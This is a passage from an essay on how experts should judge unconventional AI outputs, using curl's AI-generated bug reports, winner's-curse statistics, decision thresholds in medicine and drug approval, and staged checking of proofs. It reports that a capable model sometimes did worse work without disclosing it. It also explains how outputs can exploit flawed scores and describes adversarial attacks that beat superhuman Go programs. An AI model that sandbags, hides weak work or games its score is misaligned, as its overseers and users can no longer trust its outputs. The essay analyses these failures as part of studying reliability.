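Mythos's short list of findings is weak evidence that it was no better than earlier tools. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes, so the easiest problems were gone, as Stenberg acknowledged. He still concluded that the excitement over Mythos was mostly marketing. In September an Anthropic researcher used the company's OSS Scanner, which presumably relies on its AI models, to find one of the worst flaws in curl in years. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own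 code on the victim's computer. The report included a program that reproduced the attack, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, according to Stenberg.

### When blanket doubt became outdated

Until August 2025, the curl team could have discarded every report that looked AI-generated without missing a known vulnerability. Stenberg was right to doubt such reports, and he had evidence for his doubt because his team had read them.

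After that, whether skepticism was justified depended on who had sent the report. By the end of September, it was a mistake to doubt lists from people who used specialised tools and knew how to judge the results. Anonymous reports through HackerOne still warranted skepticism for several more months. Stenberg treated the two separately, praising Rogers's list while continuing to complain about slop. Someone who pooled them would have trusted the anonymous reports too much and Rogers's list too little.

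By April 2026, AI-assisted vulnerability reports to curl were genuine about as often as human reports had been in 2024, so AI involvement was no longer a reason to doubt them. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that more than one report a day was arriving in May. If 15% of them were genuine, rejecting them all would have meant missing about one real vulnerability a week. Stenberg then expected curl to publish at least 60 vulnerabilities in 2026, whereas the reward scheme had produced 81 in more than six years.

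It still made sense to doubt that any particular report described a vulnerability, because about 85% did not. The same was true when people wrote the reports. The extra doubt about reports written with AI became outdated, as did the assumption that a report was worthless if it failed to show a vulnerability.

It is harder to say why the reports improved. Better models are an obvious explanation, but the curl team had also stopped paying rewards and had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub and back (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*), and either change could have altered who sent reports. In Stenberg's poll, which he called unscientific, developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. That points towards better tools, since curl's changes would not have affected reports to Firefox.

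### How much old evidence should count

When a new model appears, an expert has a long record of outputs from earlier models and a short record from the new one. Suppose that 5 of 100 reports from earlier models were correct, and so were 3 of the first 20 from the new model. Combining the records gives 8 correct out of 120, or 6.7%. Using only the new model's reports gives 15%, but with only 20 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

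A compromise is to let each old report count as a fraction of a new one. If that fraction is w, then

estimate = (w × old correct + new correct) / (w × old total + new total)

With a weight of one fifth, the 100 old reports count as 20 with one correct. The estimate is then 4 out of 40, or 10%.

| Weight on the 100 old reports | After 20 new reports, 3 correct | After 200 new reports, 30 correct |
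|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| One fifth | 10% | 14.1% |
| None | 15% | 15% |

The weight given to older results matters less as new results accumulate. Choosing it takes judgment, but an expert who has been through previous model changes can test her choice by applying several weights to the records she had then and seeing which would have best predicted the next batch of results. She doesn't need to choose a weight if she would act the same way on an estimate of 6.7% as on one of 15%.

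Discounting older results can also lower the estimate of an AI's reliability. If 95 of 100 old reports had been correct and only 15 of 20 new ones were, giving the old reports full weight would produce an estimate of 92%, while giving them one fifth weight would produce 85%. An expert with a good opinion of a system should be just as ready to discount its older record.

Three kinds of change should trigger a discount:

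- **A new model.** Aletheia's 6.5% success rate from December 2025 is weak evidence about the model behind OpenAI's release of October 2026. A small update to the same model calls for a smaller discount.
- **A new task.** A record of finding bugs in curl says fairly little about how well the same system can judge their severity, or find bugs in a program that no AI has scanned before.
- **A new way of selecting outputs.** Curl's record became less relevant when the rewards ended, even if nobody had improved a model that month. The same happens when a company starts to screen its system's answers or stops doing so.

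If the expert knows how a change affects the outputs, she should use that knowledge instead of a general discount. For example, if a company now releases only proofs that a computer has checked, its old failure rate for unchecked proofs is nearly irrelevant.

After one of these changes, the expert should keep her old counts but give them less weight, and check a batch of new outputs. She should choose the batch at random, so that it includes outputs she would have rejected on sight, and count odd and ordinary outputs separately. If she checks only outputs that look promising, her taste will affect the new figure. If she rejects everything unread, she will have no new counts with which to revise the estimate.

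A random batch can reveal a change fairly quickly. If the true rate were still 5%, three or more of 20 reports would be correct about 7.5% of the time, so the result in the example could easily be luck. Nine or more of 60 would be correct only about 0.3% of the time. At one report a day, a team would need about two months to collect that evidence.

### Strengths that do not carry over

An expert who updates in this way can still have good reasons to doubt particular outputs from a system that is excellent on average, because its ability may vary a good deal from task to task. Within mathematics, Litt found that models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where they could write code to explore the possibilities, but poor at algebraic geometry, where they had broader knowledge of the literature than a graduate student but did much less with it. People usually acquire knowledge and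 skill together, so an expert impressed by a system's knowledge can easily overestimate its reasoning. AI has since gone far beyond the contest-level problems that Litt then considered its limit, so his assessment of particular fields is out of date. But his general advice to think of a model as a mathematician with its own strengths and weaknesses remains sensible.

He also noticed that different models tend to solve the same problems, while human mathematicians vary much more in which ones they solve. If one model does badly in some part of a field, asking another model may therefore help less than asking a second colleague would.

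The curl reports show that AI performance can be uneven within a single piece of work. Stenberg finds that AI is now very good at discovering defects and often supplies a working demonstration, but is still bad at separating vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, as are human reporters. A sensible reader would therefore take the reported defect seriously but remain skeptical of its claimed severity. Ability also doesn't guarantee effort. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a highly capable model sometimes did worse work without disclosing it.

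### The best of many candidates

A more capable system can often generate hundreds of designs, score them and present the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, even if the scoring is fair, because the winning design has usually been lucky as well as good. Harrison and March wrote about this effect in 1984, and Smith and Winkler called it the optimizer's curse in 2006, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes. It is also known as the winner's curse, and one common measure of it, set out in *Valuing Winners* (2026), is how far the chosen option's score exceeds its own true value.

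Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. In its simplest form, with independent errors,

expected overstatement = (1 − r) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and r is the share of their variance (σ²) that comes from real differences in quality. The factor κ is the expected number of standard deviations between the best candidate and the mean, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.

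For example, suppose 16 designs differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test adds random errors with a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and r is 9/25. The winner will score about 8.9 points above average but will be only about 3.2 points better than average. It is still the best choice on the evidence, but the expert should expect its true quality to be well below its score.

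This problem can be worse for unconventional candidates, because tests are often less accurate for designs unlike those they were built for. Suppose the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point for 50 familiar designs and 4 points for 50 unusual ones. Even if all 100 designs are equally good, the one with the highest score will almost always be unusual, and its score will be about 9 points too high. An engineer who sees only this design has good reason to doubt it, even if she would have no particular reason to doubt an unusual design chosen at random.

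Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions and kept the best one if it outscored the current version on a small test. They also scored versions on 600 separate questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. In the main study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on a 16-question test than on the separate questions. With a 256-question test, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

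However, more cautious rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better final instructions. The evidence therefore supports doubting the winner's score more than refusing to use the winner. Testing the starting and final versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. An expert can similarly ask for a new test of the chosen design, using cases that were not used to choose it.

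### Answers that exploit the score

New cases don't help if the scoring method is flawed. Suppose a program rates bridge designs by cost and simulated strength, but the simulation omits wind. A design that saves money by leaving out wind bracing will score well every time.

Greater capability can make this problem worse. Suppose 2 of 1,000 possible designs exploit the flaw in the score, and both outscore all the others. A system that examines 20 designs at random has about a 4% chance of presenting one of these two as the best. The chance rises to 75% if it examines 500, and to 100% if it examines all 1,000. Here, a more thorough search gives an engineer less reason to trust the result. She needs to know whether the score measures everything she cares about, and an odd-looking winner is a good reason to check.

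By October 2026, curl was receiving similar reports. AI models tried strange combinations of the program's many options until something unexpected happened, and people reported the result as a vulnerability. Stenberg complained that many of these combinations would never occur in real use, or would fail so obviously that any developer would notice. The reports were accurate and could meet a literal definition of a vulnerability, but fixing the problems protected nobody. He now plans to reject more of them for that reason. The strangeness of such a report is a good reason to doubt that it matters, but not to doubt that it is accurate.

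### Blunders by superhuman Go programs

Go shows that even a system far above human level can make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program, known as an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo doesn't detect the threat in time. The original adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo at a setting well above human strength. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

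People can easily teach a beginner to defend against this attack, which suggests that developers should be able to fix the programs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on examples.** KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 92% of the games. A later adversary won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.
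- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. A new adversary still won 81% of its games against the final version, although its training took less than 5% as much computing. It did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.
- **A different design.** The researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, a vision transformer, and trained it to professional level. It lost to the same kind of attack.

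Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds such positions on purpose.

An expert who watched KataGo ignore a threatened ring would be right to call it a blunder, no matter how many champions the program could beat. Her objection would be much stronger than Redmond's first reaction to move 37, because she could point to the moves that capture the stones. But these positions are rare in ordinary games, so they give her little reason to distrust an odd KataGo move in a game between two people who are trying to play well. They matter when someone has a motive to steer a system towards its weaknesses, as a fraudster does with a bank's detection software. Even a long record from ordinary cases is then a poor guide, because the opponent chooses the cases.

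## Pricing a false acceptance against a false rejection

An expert who knows roughly how likely an output is to be correct still has to decide whether that is likely enough to act on. A cook can try an odd recipe without being 90% sure it will work, but a 90% chance that a new aircraft part will hold is far too low. The probability the expert needs depends on how much she would gain by relying on a correct output and how much she would lose by relying on a wrong one.

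### The acceptance threshold

Suppose that a correct output brings a benefit B if the expert relies on it, a wrong one causes a loss L, and rejecting the output is worth zero. If p is the probability that the output is correct, relying on it without a check is worth, on average,

p·B − (1 − p)·L

This is more than zero when

p > L / (L + B)

An expert should rely on an AI output only if its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the loss from accepting a wrong output and the benefit from accepting a correct one. If the loss equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, it is 90%, and if the benefit is nine times the loss, it is 10%. So an expert who gives an unsolicited AI proof a one in ten chance of being correct should rely on it unchecked only if a correct proof would help her more than nine times as much as a wrong one would hurt her.

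Doctors know the formula from a model by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease and H is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(H + B), the same threshold with a different letter for the loss.

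Both quantities are measured against what would happen if the suggestion were rejected, so rejection can count as zero. If a doctor already has a good treatment to offer, even an excellent AI suggestion has a small B, and she can reasonably demand more confidence in it. If she has nothing else to offer, B is larger and the threshold falls. The formula leaves out the option of gathering more evidence, which has its own drawbacks. Pauker and Kassirer added that option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

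### The same belief in three decisions

In these invented examples, three experts are each 60% confident in an unconventional AI output. An engineer can test an odd circuit board layout in a simulation, which will save her ten hours if the layout works and waste two if it doesn't. A doctor considers an unusual treatment that would give a patient 12 more months of healthy life if it is right and take away 24 if it is wrong. A railway engineer considers a change to signalling software that would save £1 million if it is sound and cause a £200 million accident if it isn't.

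| Decision | Benefit if correct | Loss if wrong | Threshold | Average result of accepting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit layout | 10 hours | 2 hours | 17% | Gain of 5.2 hours |
| Treatment | 12 months | 24 months | 67% | Loss of 2.4 months |
| Signalling change | £1 million | £200 million | 99.5% | Loss of £79.4 million |

The engineer should try the layout, and the other two should refuse, although all three think the output is probably correct.

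The doctor's decision is close enough that the patient's own values can reverse it. Djulbegovic and colleagues weight the harms of treatment by how much a person minds them compared with the harms of the disease. If this patient minds a month lost to side effects half as much as a month lost to illness, the threshold drops to 50%, and the doctor should offer the treatment.

The railway's threshold is so high that a good track record hardly helps. If 100 similar changes had all proved sound, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The railway would need about 600 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.5%. For decisions like this, experts should refuse to rely on unchecked outputs from almost any system, whatever they think of AI.

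### Rudner, Jeffrey and the evaluator's job

In the 1950s two philosophers disagreed about whether scientists should apply such thresholds. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot avoid it. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

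Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose a test finds no active virus in a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. The result might make a vet confident enough to inoculate pet monkeys without making a doctor confident enough to inoculate children. No single verdict of safe or unsafe would suit both, and the strictest possible standard would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey therefore thought that the scientist should report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet decide, or else judge each use separately.

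Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 95% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists have no more business accepting that hypothesis than any other. He conceded that his view had serious difficulties, including that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to report. An adviser who may say only "likely" or "unlikely", for example, must choose the cutoff between them.

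Expert evaluators of AI outputs can be making a decision themselves or informing other people's decisions. A doctor treating a patient has to decide, as Rudner says. But suppose a chemist assesses an AI's claim that a new coating is harmless, for a database that many companies consult, and is 95% sure it is right. A maker of garden tools could reasonably use the coating, but a maker of baby bottles should not. The chemist should enter "95%", because "accepted" or "rejected" would make the decision for both companies. Graders whose verdicts train an AI system are in the same position, since they can't know how people will use its later answers. If a form allows only "accepted" or "rejected", an evaluator can at least note which losses and benefits she considered.

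She should also keep her fear of a bad outcome out of the probability she reports. Suppose she is 90% sure a treatment will work but reports 70% to be safe, and the hospital requires 80%, a threshold that already allows for the possible harm. The hospital will refuse a treatment it would have accepted on her honest estimate, because the harm has been counted twice.

For cases where an expert has no basis for any probability, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a missed benefit counts as a loss, an expert following the rule rejects an output whenever L is larger than B. A railway that followed it would refuse the signalling change even at 99.9% confidence, when accepting would gain about £800,000 on average. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as an opponent who deliberately picks the worst case,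 though he thought that extreme caution is sometimes wise and that nobody had explained when. The rule makes more sense against real opponents, such as fraudsters.

### Pricing the errors in drug approval

Drug regulators sometimes approve drugs that don't work and reject drugs that do. In a standard clinical trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever disease it is for. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm from both errors and calculated which false acceptance rate would harm patients least on average. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this calculation, the usual 2.5% is too strict for pancreatic cancer, at about a tenth of the best rate, and too lenient for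 prostate cancer, at almost twice the best rate.

The working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) measures the harm of each error on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, which the paper scores at 0.07 per patient, the average severity of harm from medical treatment in the United States. Withholding a useful drug leaves patients with the disease. The paper estimates a disease's severity by adding the deaths it causes to the years that people live with disability because of it, then dividing by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, while prostate cancer scores 0.05, partly because it already has good treatments.

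They also counted harm during the trial, either to participants who take a useless drug or to everyone else who waits for a useful one. They assumed a new drug has an even chance of working, and looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

The acceptance threshold explains most of the difference between the two cancers. With a loss of 0.07 and a benefit of 0.71, a regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug once the chance that it works exceeds 9%. With the same loss but a benefit of 0.05, the threshold for a prostate cancer drug is 58%.

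The 28% error rate is the share of ineffective drugs that would be approved. The share of approved drugs that are ineffective also depends on how many candidates work. If 100 of 200 candidates for pancreatic cancer work, about 99 of those and 28 of the other 100 would pass the working paper's best trial, so about 22% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

The exact percentages depend on debatable assumptions. If only one candidate in five worked, the best error rate for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would be about 14% instead of 28%. The model also gives every drug the same side effects, although some are far more toxic. And a more lenient standard might attract weaker candidates, as curl's rewards seem to have attracted junk reports. But even 14% is more than five times the usual 2.5%, so the case for treating the two cancers differently is much stronger than the case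 for any particular figure.

Montazerhodjat and Lo note that 2.5% and similar conventions came to medicine from manufacturing, so standards for goods like Rudner's belt buckles may have helped to set the standard for cancer drugs. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026. But the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that the first design approach in the guidance is still "Calibration to Type I Error Rate", where the error rate is the chance that a useless drug passes.

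The people who bear the consequences could also decide how much weight each kind of error gets. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that patients with a serious, fast-moving illness may accept more uncertainty in return for earlier access, while those with a milder condition and other treatments may prefer to wait.

### Why the two errors rarely cost the same

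Being able to undo a mistake lowers the loss only if somebody notices the mistake. Suppose a correct output is worth 10 and a wrong one loses 1 if someone catches it promptly. If every error is caught promptly, accepting an output is worthwhile when its probability of being correct is above 9%. If one error in ten goes unnoticed and loses 100, the average loss rises to 10.9 and the threshold to 52%. An expert can sometimes also limit the loss by relying on an output only in part, as when a hospital tries a new rota on a single ward. Some decisions don't allow this. Jeffrey gave the example of a skater, who can't arrange to fall only part of the way through the ice.

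An expert can return to a design she rejected, but in practice she seldom has a reason to. And when a patient has three months to live, withholding an effective drug is as irreversible as prescribing a lethal one.

When people build on an output, the loss grows if it is wrong and the benefit grows if it is right. One sign error, for example, led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. If 20 later projects depend on an output, B and L might both be 20 times as large. The threshold would then stay the same, but a wrong decision in either direction would lose 20 times as much. The threshold rises only if the loss from undoing a project built on an error exceeds what the project would have gained from a correct result. That is plausible for a bridge, but less so for a paper that its author can rewrite.

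Very large benefits can justify accepting outputs that are nearly always wrong. Jeffrey illustrated this with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates recommends inquiry without being sure that it can produce knowledge. Jeffrey calculated that if the stakes are 1,000 to one, inquiry is rational even if the probability that it can produce knowledge is 0.001. He stressed that this kind of faith is a commitment to a line of action, not a belief that the thesis is true. Likewise, a mathematician can spend an afternoon on an AI's strange idea even if she thinks it is almost certainly wrong.

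The argument for accepting unconventional outputs because a few may be very valuable depends heavily on how rare those few are. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are correct, nine of them worth 1 each and one worth 500, and accepting a wrong output loses 2. Accepting all 100 gives a net gain of 329, but without the output worth 500 it would give a loss. If such an output turns up once in 1,000 instead of once in 100, accepting everything loses about 120 per 100 outputs. An expert would have to check several hundred outputs to tell these two situations apart with any confidence. She also shouldn't estimate the benefit from the output's own description of it, because wrong outputs can describe benefits as large as a cure for cancer.

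### Errors that leave a trace

People can usually trace a false acceptance to whoever approved it, but a false rejection often leaves no evidence of the mistake. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) makes this argument about the FDA. Newspapers can name the victims of a harmful drug the agency approved, while the people who die for lack of a good drug it rejected lie in an "invisible graveyard". A paper from the Mercatus Center, a policy institute, similarly says that fear of blame for approved products has made the agency too cautious.

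Both cite Montazerhodjat and Lo, whose results only partly support them. In the working paper, the usual 2.5% rate was stricter than the best rate for 20 of the 25 diseases. It was too lenient for the other five, including the three most common (chronic lung disease, diabetes and chronic kidney disease). If fear of blame were the whole explanation, the standard should be too strict for these five as well. A simpler explanation is that trials use one conventional figure for every disease.

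The incentive is real, and it applies to anyone who reviews AI outputs. Suppose an unusual treatment brings patients a benefit of 10 if it is right and a loss of 5 if it is wrong. The doctor who approves it gains 1 in praise if it is right and loses 9 in blame if it is wrong. If she refuses it, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. An executive who has promised investors results from AI has different incentives. He gains 5 from a success and loses only 1 from a failure, which will probably come to light after he has moved on.

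| Whose interests | Benefit if correct | Loss if wrong | Threshold | Average result at 60% | Average result at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 5 | 33% | +4 | −1.25 |
| Doctor who fears blame | 1 | 9 | 90% | −3 | −6.5 |
| Executive who has promised results | 5 | 1 | 17% | +2.6 | +0.5 |

At 60% confidence, the doctor protects herself by refusing, and patients lose 400 units of benefit for every 100 refusals. She can refuse even if she is rational and has an accurate view of the AI. Better evidence of its reliability won't change her decision unless it raises her confidence above 90%.

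Some experiments suggest that these personal consequences are worse when the advice comes from AI. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that people feel more regret after relying on AI than after relying on human advice, and that going against what others do makes the regret stronger. An expert who accepts an unconventional AI output may well be doing both. Sharing the work with an AI may not spread the responsibility either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people's trust depended mainly on how well the human adviser had performed, even when an AI visibly caught and corrected the adviser's errors.

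### When a rejection is on the record

Rejecting an AI's advice doesn't always protect a doctor from blame, however. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose decision harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor less liable for following a recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of nonstandard care gave no similar protection. This experiment is the closest of these to the case of an unconventional output, and it counts against the idea that jurors punish doctors only for following nonstandard AI advice. Doctors who expect rejecting such advice to be safer may be wrong, though colleagues and employers could judge them differently from jurors.

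Rejecting an AI's advice can be especially risky for an expert when the advice is on record. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (March 2026) describes a study in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after an AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result.

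This blame changes the doctor's sums, because a refusal is no longer worth zero to her. Let b be her reward for accepting a correct output, l the blame for accepting a wrong one and k the blame for rejecting a correct one. Her threshold becomes

l / (l + b + k)

With b at 1 and l at 9, as in the table, a k of 17 lowers her threshold from 90% to the patients' 33%. A k of 40 lowers it to 18%, so she accepts treatments that do more harm than good on average. More blame for false rejections therefore helps patients only until her threshold reaches theirs.

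The mock jurors judged only cases that had ended badly and in which the AI's advice was on file. A patient who never hears of the unusual drug an AI suggested has no reason to sue, so k can be high for a missed bleed but close to zero for a missed discovery. The same doctor may then be too quick to defer to an AI's routine warnings and to reject its original ideas.

### When the rewards favour acceptance

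An executive like the one in the table errs in the other direction. At 25%, he gains from going ahead with a treatment that harms patients on average. He benefits as long as investors believe the hype about AI, even if he doesn't. A scientist who wants a striking announcement can have the same incentive, as can a hospital department that has to justify an expensive AI system by using it. If such people also choose the reviewers, they may stop asking an expert who keeps objecting, which gives her a private reason to approve.

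Commercial interests can also favor rejection. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that a drug company's shareholders would pay for wrongful-death lawsuits, so they may worry more about side effects than a patient dying of pancreatic cancer does. Whether a company accepts too much or too little depends on how much of the loss it must pay and how soon.

An institution can reduce both distortions by choosing a threshold before anyone knows how a case will end. A hospital might let its doctors offer unusual AI-recommended treatments that they think have more than a 33% chance of working, and judge the doctors on how accurate their probabilities are over many cases. Evidence about error rates may help defend them in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, half of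 the mock jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did after hearing how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong. The hospital would still have to support its doctors when a treatment fails, since even if their probabilities are accurate, four in ten of the treatments they rate at 60% will fail.

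## Deciding what to check and how far

An expert who thinks an AI output is probably wrong may still have good reason to check it. People who are sure their lottery ticket has lost still check the winning numbers before throwing it away, because checking takes almost no effort. The acceptance threshold applies when the expert must accept or reject an output as it stands. When she can also check whether it is correct, her doubts alone don't determine what she should do.

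### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check always shows whether an output is correct, and costs k. An expert who checks receives the benefit B of every correct output and avoids the loss L from every wrong one, but pays k each time. If p is the probability that the output is correct, checking is worth p·B − k on average. Rejecting is worth zero, and accepting without a check is worth p·B − (1 − p)·L. So checking beats rejection when

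p > k / B

and beats acceptance when

p < 1 − k / L

With a benefit of 100 and a loss of 50, the best choice depends on k as follows:

| Cost of the check | Reject unread | Check | Accept unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | 1% to 98% | Above 98% |
| 5 | Below 5% | 5% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 20 | Below 20% | 20% to 60% | Above 60% |
| 40 | Below 33% | Never | Above 33% |

If the cost of checking, k, is 40, checking beats rejection only at probabilities above 40% and beats acceptance only at probabilities below 20%. No probability meets both conditions, so the expert has to decide without checking, using the ordinary threshold of 33%. Checking stops being the best option at any probability once k reaches B·L/(B + L), which is about 33 here.

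The 6.5% success rate of Aletheia's candidate solutions is just inside the range where checking is worthwhile if each check takes 5 units. Checking 100 such candidates would take 500 units and find correct solutions worth 650, a net gain of 150. Accepting all 100 unchecked would lose 4,025. So a mathematician who expects each candidate to be wrong should still check them all. If each check took 7 units, she would lose 50 by checking and should reject them all unread, even though her opinion of the candidates would be the same.

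Checking is becoming easier in mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers in Lean, and links to instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. If a check that used to take 5 units of effort now takes 1, even outputs with a 2% chance of being correct become worth checking.

Most checks make mistakes, however. Let a be the share of correct outputs that pass and b the share of wrong ones that pass. If the expert accepts whatever passes, checking is worth p·a·B − (1 − p)·b·L − k, and it beats rejection when

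p > (k + b·L) / (a·B + b·L)

A check that costs 5, passes 90% of correct outputs and passes 10% of wrong ones is worth using when the chance that an output is correct is between about 10.5% and 73%. For an error-free check at the same cost, the range is 5% to 90%. At 6.5%, the imperfect check would lose an average of almost 4 per output checked, because correct outputs that pass bring in about 5.9, wrong outputs that pass lose about 4.7, and the check costs 5.

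### Checking in stages

An expert can avoid thoroughly checking every output by starting with easier checks, as Aletheia's graders did. In this invented example, she receives 1,000 outputs, 65 of them correct. A full review never errs but takes 20 units of effort.

| Stage | Cost per output | Outputs examined | Correct ones left | Wrong ones left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen | 0.5 | 1,000 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
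| Search for a specific error | 2 | 300 | 57 | 63 | 48% |
| Independent test | 4 | 120 | 55 | 15 | 79% |
| Full expert review | 20 | 70 | 55 | 0 | 100% |

Reviewing all 1,000 outputs in full would cost 20,000 and find 65 correct ones worth 6,500. The four stages cost 2,980 and find 55 worth 5,500. The expert misses ten correct outputs this way, but without the earlier stages, her review would cost more than the correct outputs are worth.

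In the quick screen, which takes minutes, the expert checks whether the output answers the question and whether it contradicts anything well established. In the second stage, she finds the step the argument depends on most and tries to refute it, perhaps with a small case that she can work out by hand. She can also ask a different AI model to find the first false step, then check that step herself. An independent test checks the result by another method, such as a new calculation, a repeat of the experiment or a formal proof. In a full review, a specialist reads everything.

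She does not always need to do the full review. If each wrong output she relies on costs her 50, the 15 that pass the independent test would cost 750, while reviewing the last 70 outputs would cost 1,400, so she should stop after the test and accept all 70. If each wrong output costs her 200, the 15 would cost 3,000 and the full review would be worth it.

If she drops an output early, she should record it as "not pursued" rather than "wrong", since she has learned only that another hour on it was unlikely to be worthwhile.

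### Aaronson's ten signs

The best-known quick screen for mathematics is *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, published in January 2008 by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He asked how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He feared becoming known as the reactionary who missed a genius, but he also feared spending his life proofreading cranks' work.

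His list was for papers by people. This is how each sign seems likely to fare with a paper by an AI:

| Sign that the claim is wrong | Value for AI output |
|---|---|
| The authors don't use TeX, mathematicians' standard typesetting system | None |
| They don't understand the question | High |
| The argument would also prove something much stronger, and maybe false | High |
| It conflicts with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions | High |
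| Firm claims turn into "seems to work" by the end | Some, if it happens |
| The paper jumps into technicalities without a new idea | Reduced |
| It doesn't build on earlier work | Low |
| It spends pages on standard material | Low |
| It dwells on grand practical or philosophical consequences | Low |
| The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Reduced |

Aaronson thought that checking whether a paper was written in TeX caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, with very few false alarms. If 60% of wrong papers and 2% of correct ones lacked TeX, the lack of it multiplied the odds that a paper was wrong by 30. But AI systems typeset correct and incorrect proofs equally well, so the test no longer works on them. A language model can also imitate a professional introduction and cite dozens of earlier papers, so the other signs of inexperience have the same weakness. An expert can still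 check whether the cited theorems exist and apply to the case at hand.

Warning signs that concern the mathematics itself should still be useful when the author is an AI. If a proof that one type of puzzle is hard would work equally well for a type that computers solve quickly, the proof is wrong whoever wrote it. Misreading the question is also a common fault in AI proofs. Aletheia, for example, produced 50 that were valid but irrelevant.

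The two signs marked "reduced" depend on Aaronson's assumption that if standard manipulations could solve a famous problem, somebody would have solved it already. But people get tired, and an AI can push a standard method much further than anyone had the patience to. Aaronson's signs were hard to apply even in 2008. A commenter objected that *PRIMES is in P*, a celebrated and correct paper that gave a fast test for prime numbers, would have failed three of them. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a new idea in the paper and a reason nobody had thought of it sooner.

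He warned that a paper can fail some of the tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong, so the list only helps a reader decide what to read. He also anticipated the suggestion that authors should write their proofs in a form that computers can check, which is how the most famous proof of all arrived eighteen years later. He dismissed the suggestion because it didn't help someone who already had a doubtful paper to assess.

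### Seventeen million lines of Lean

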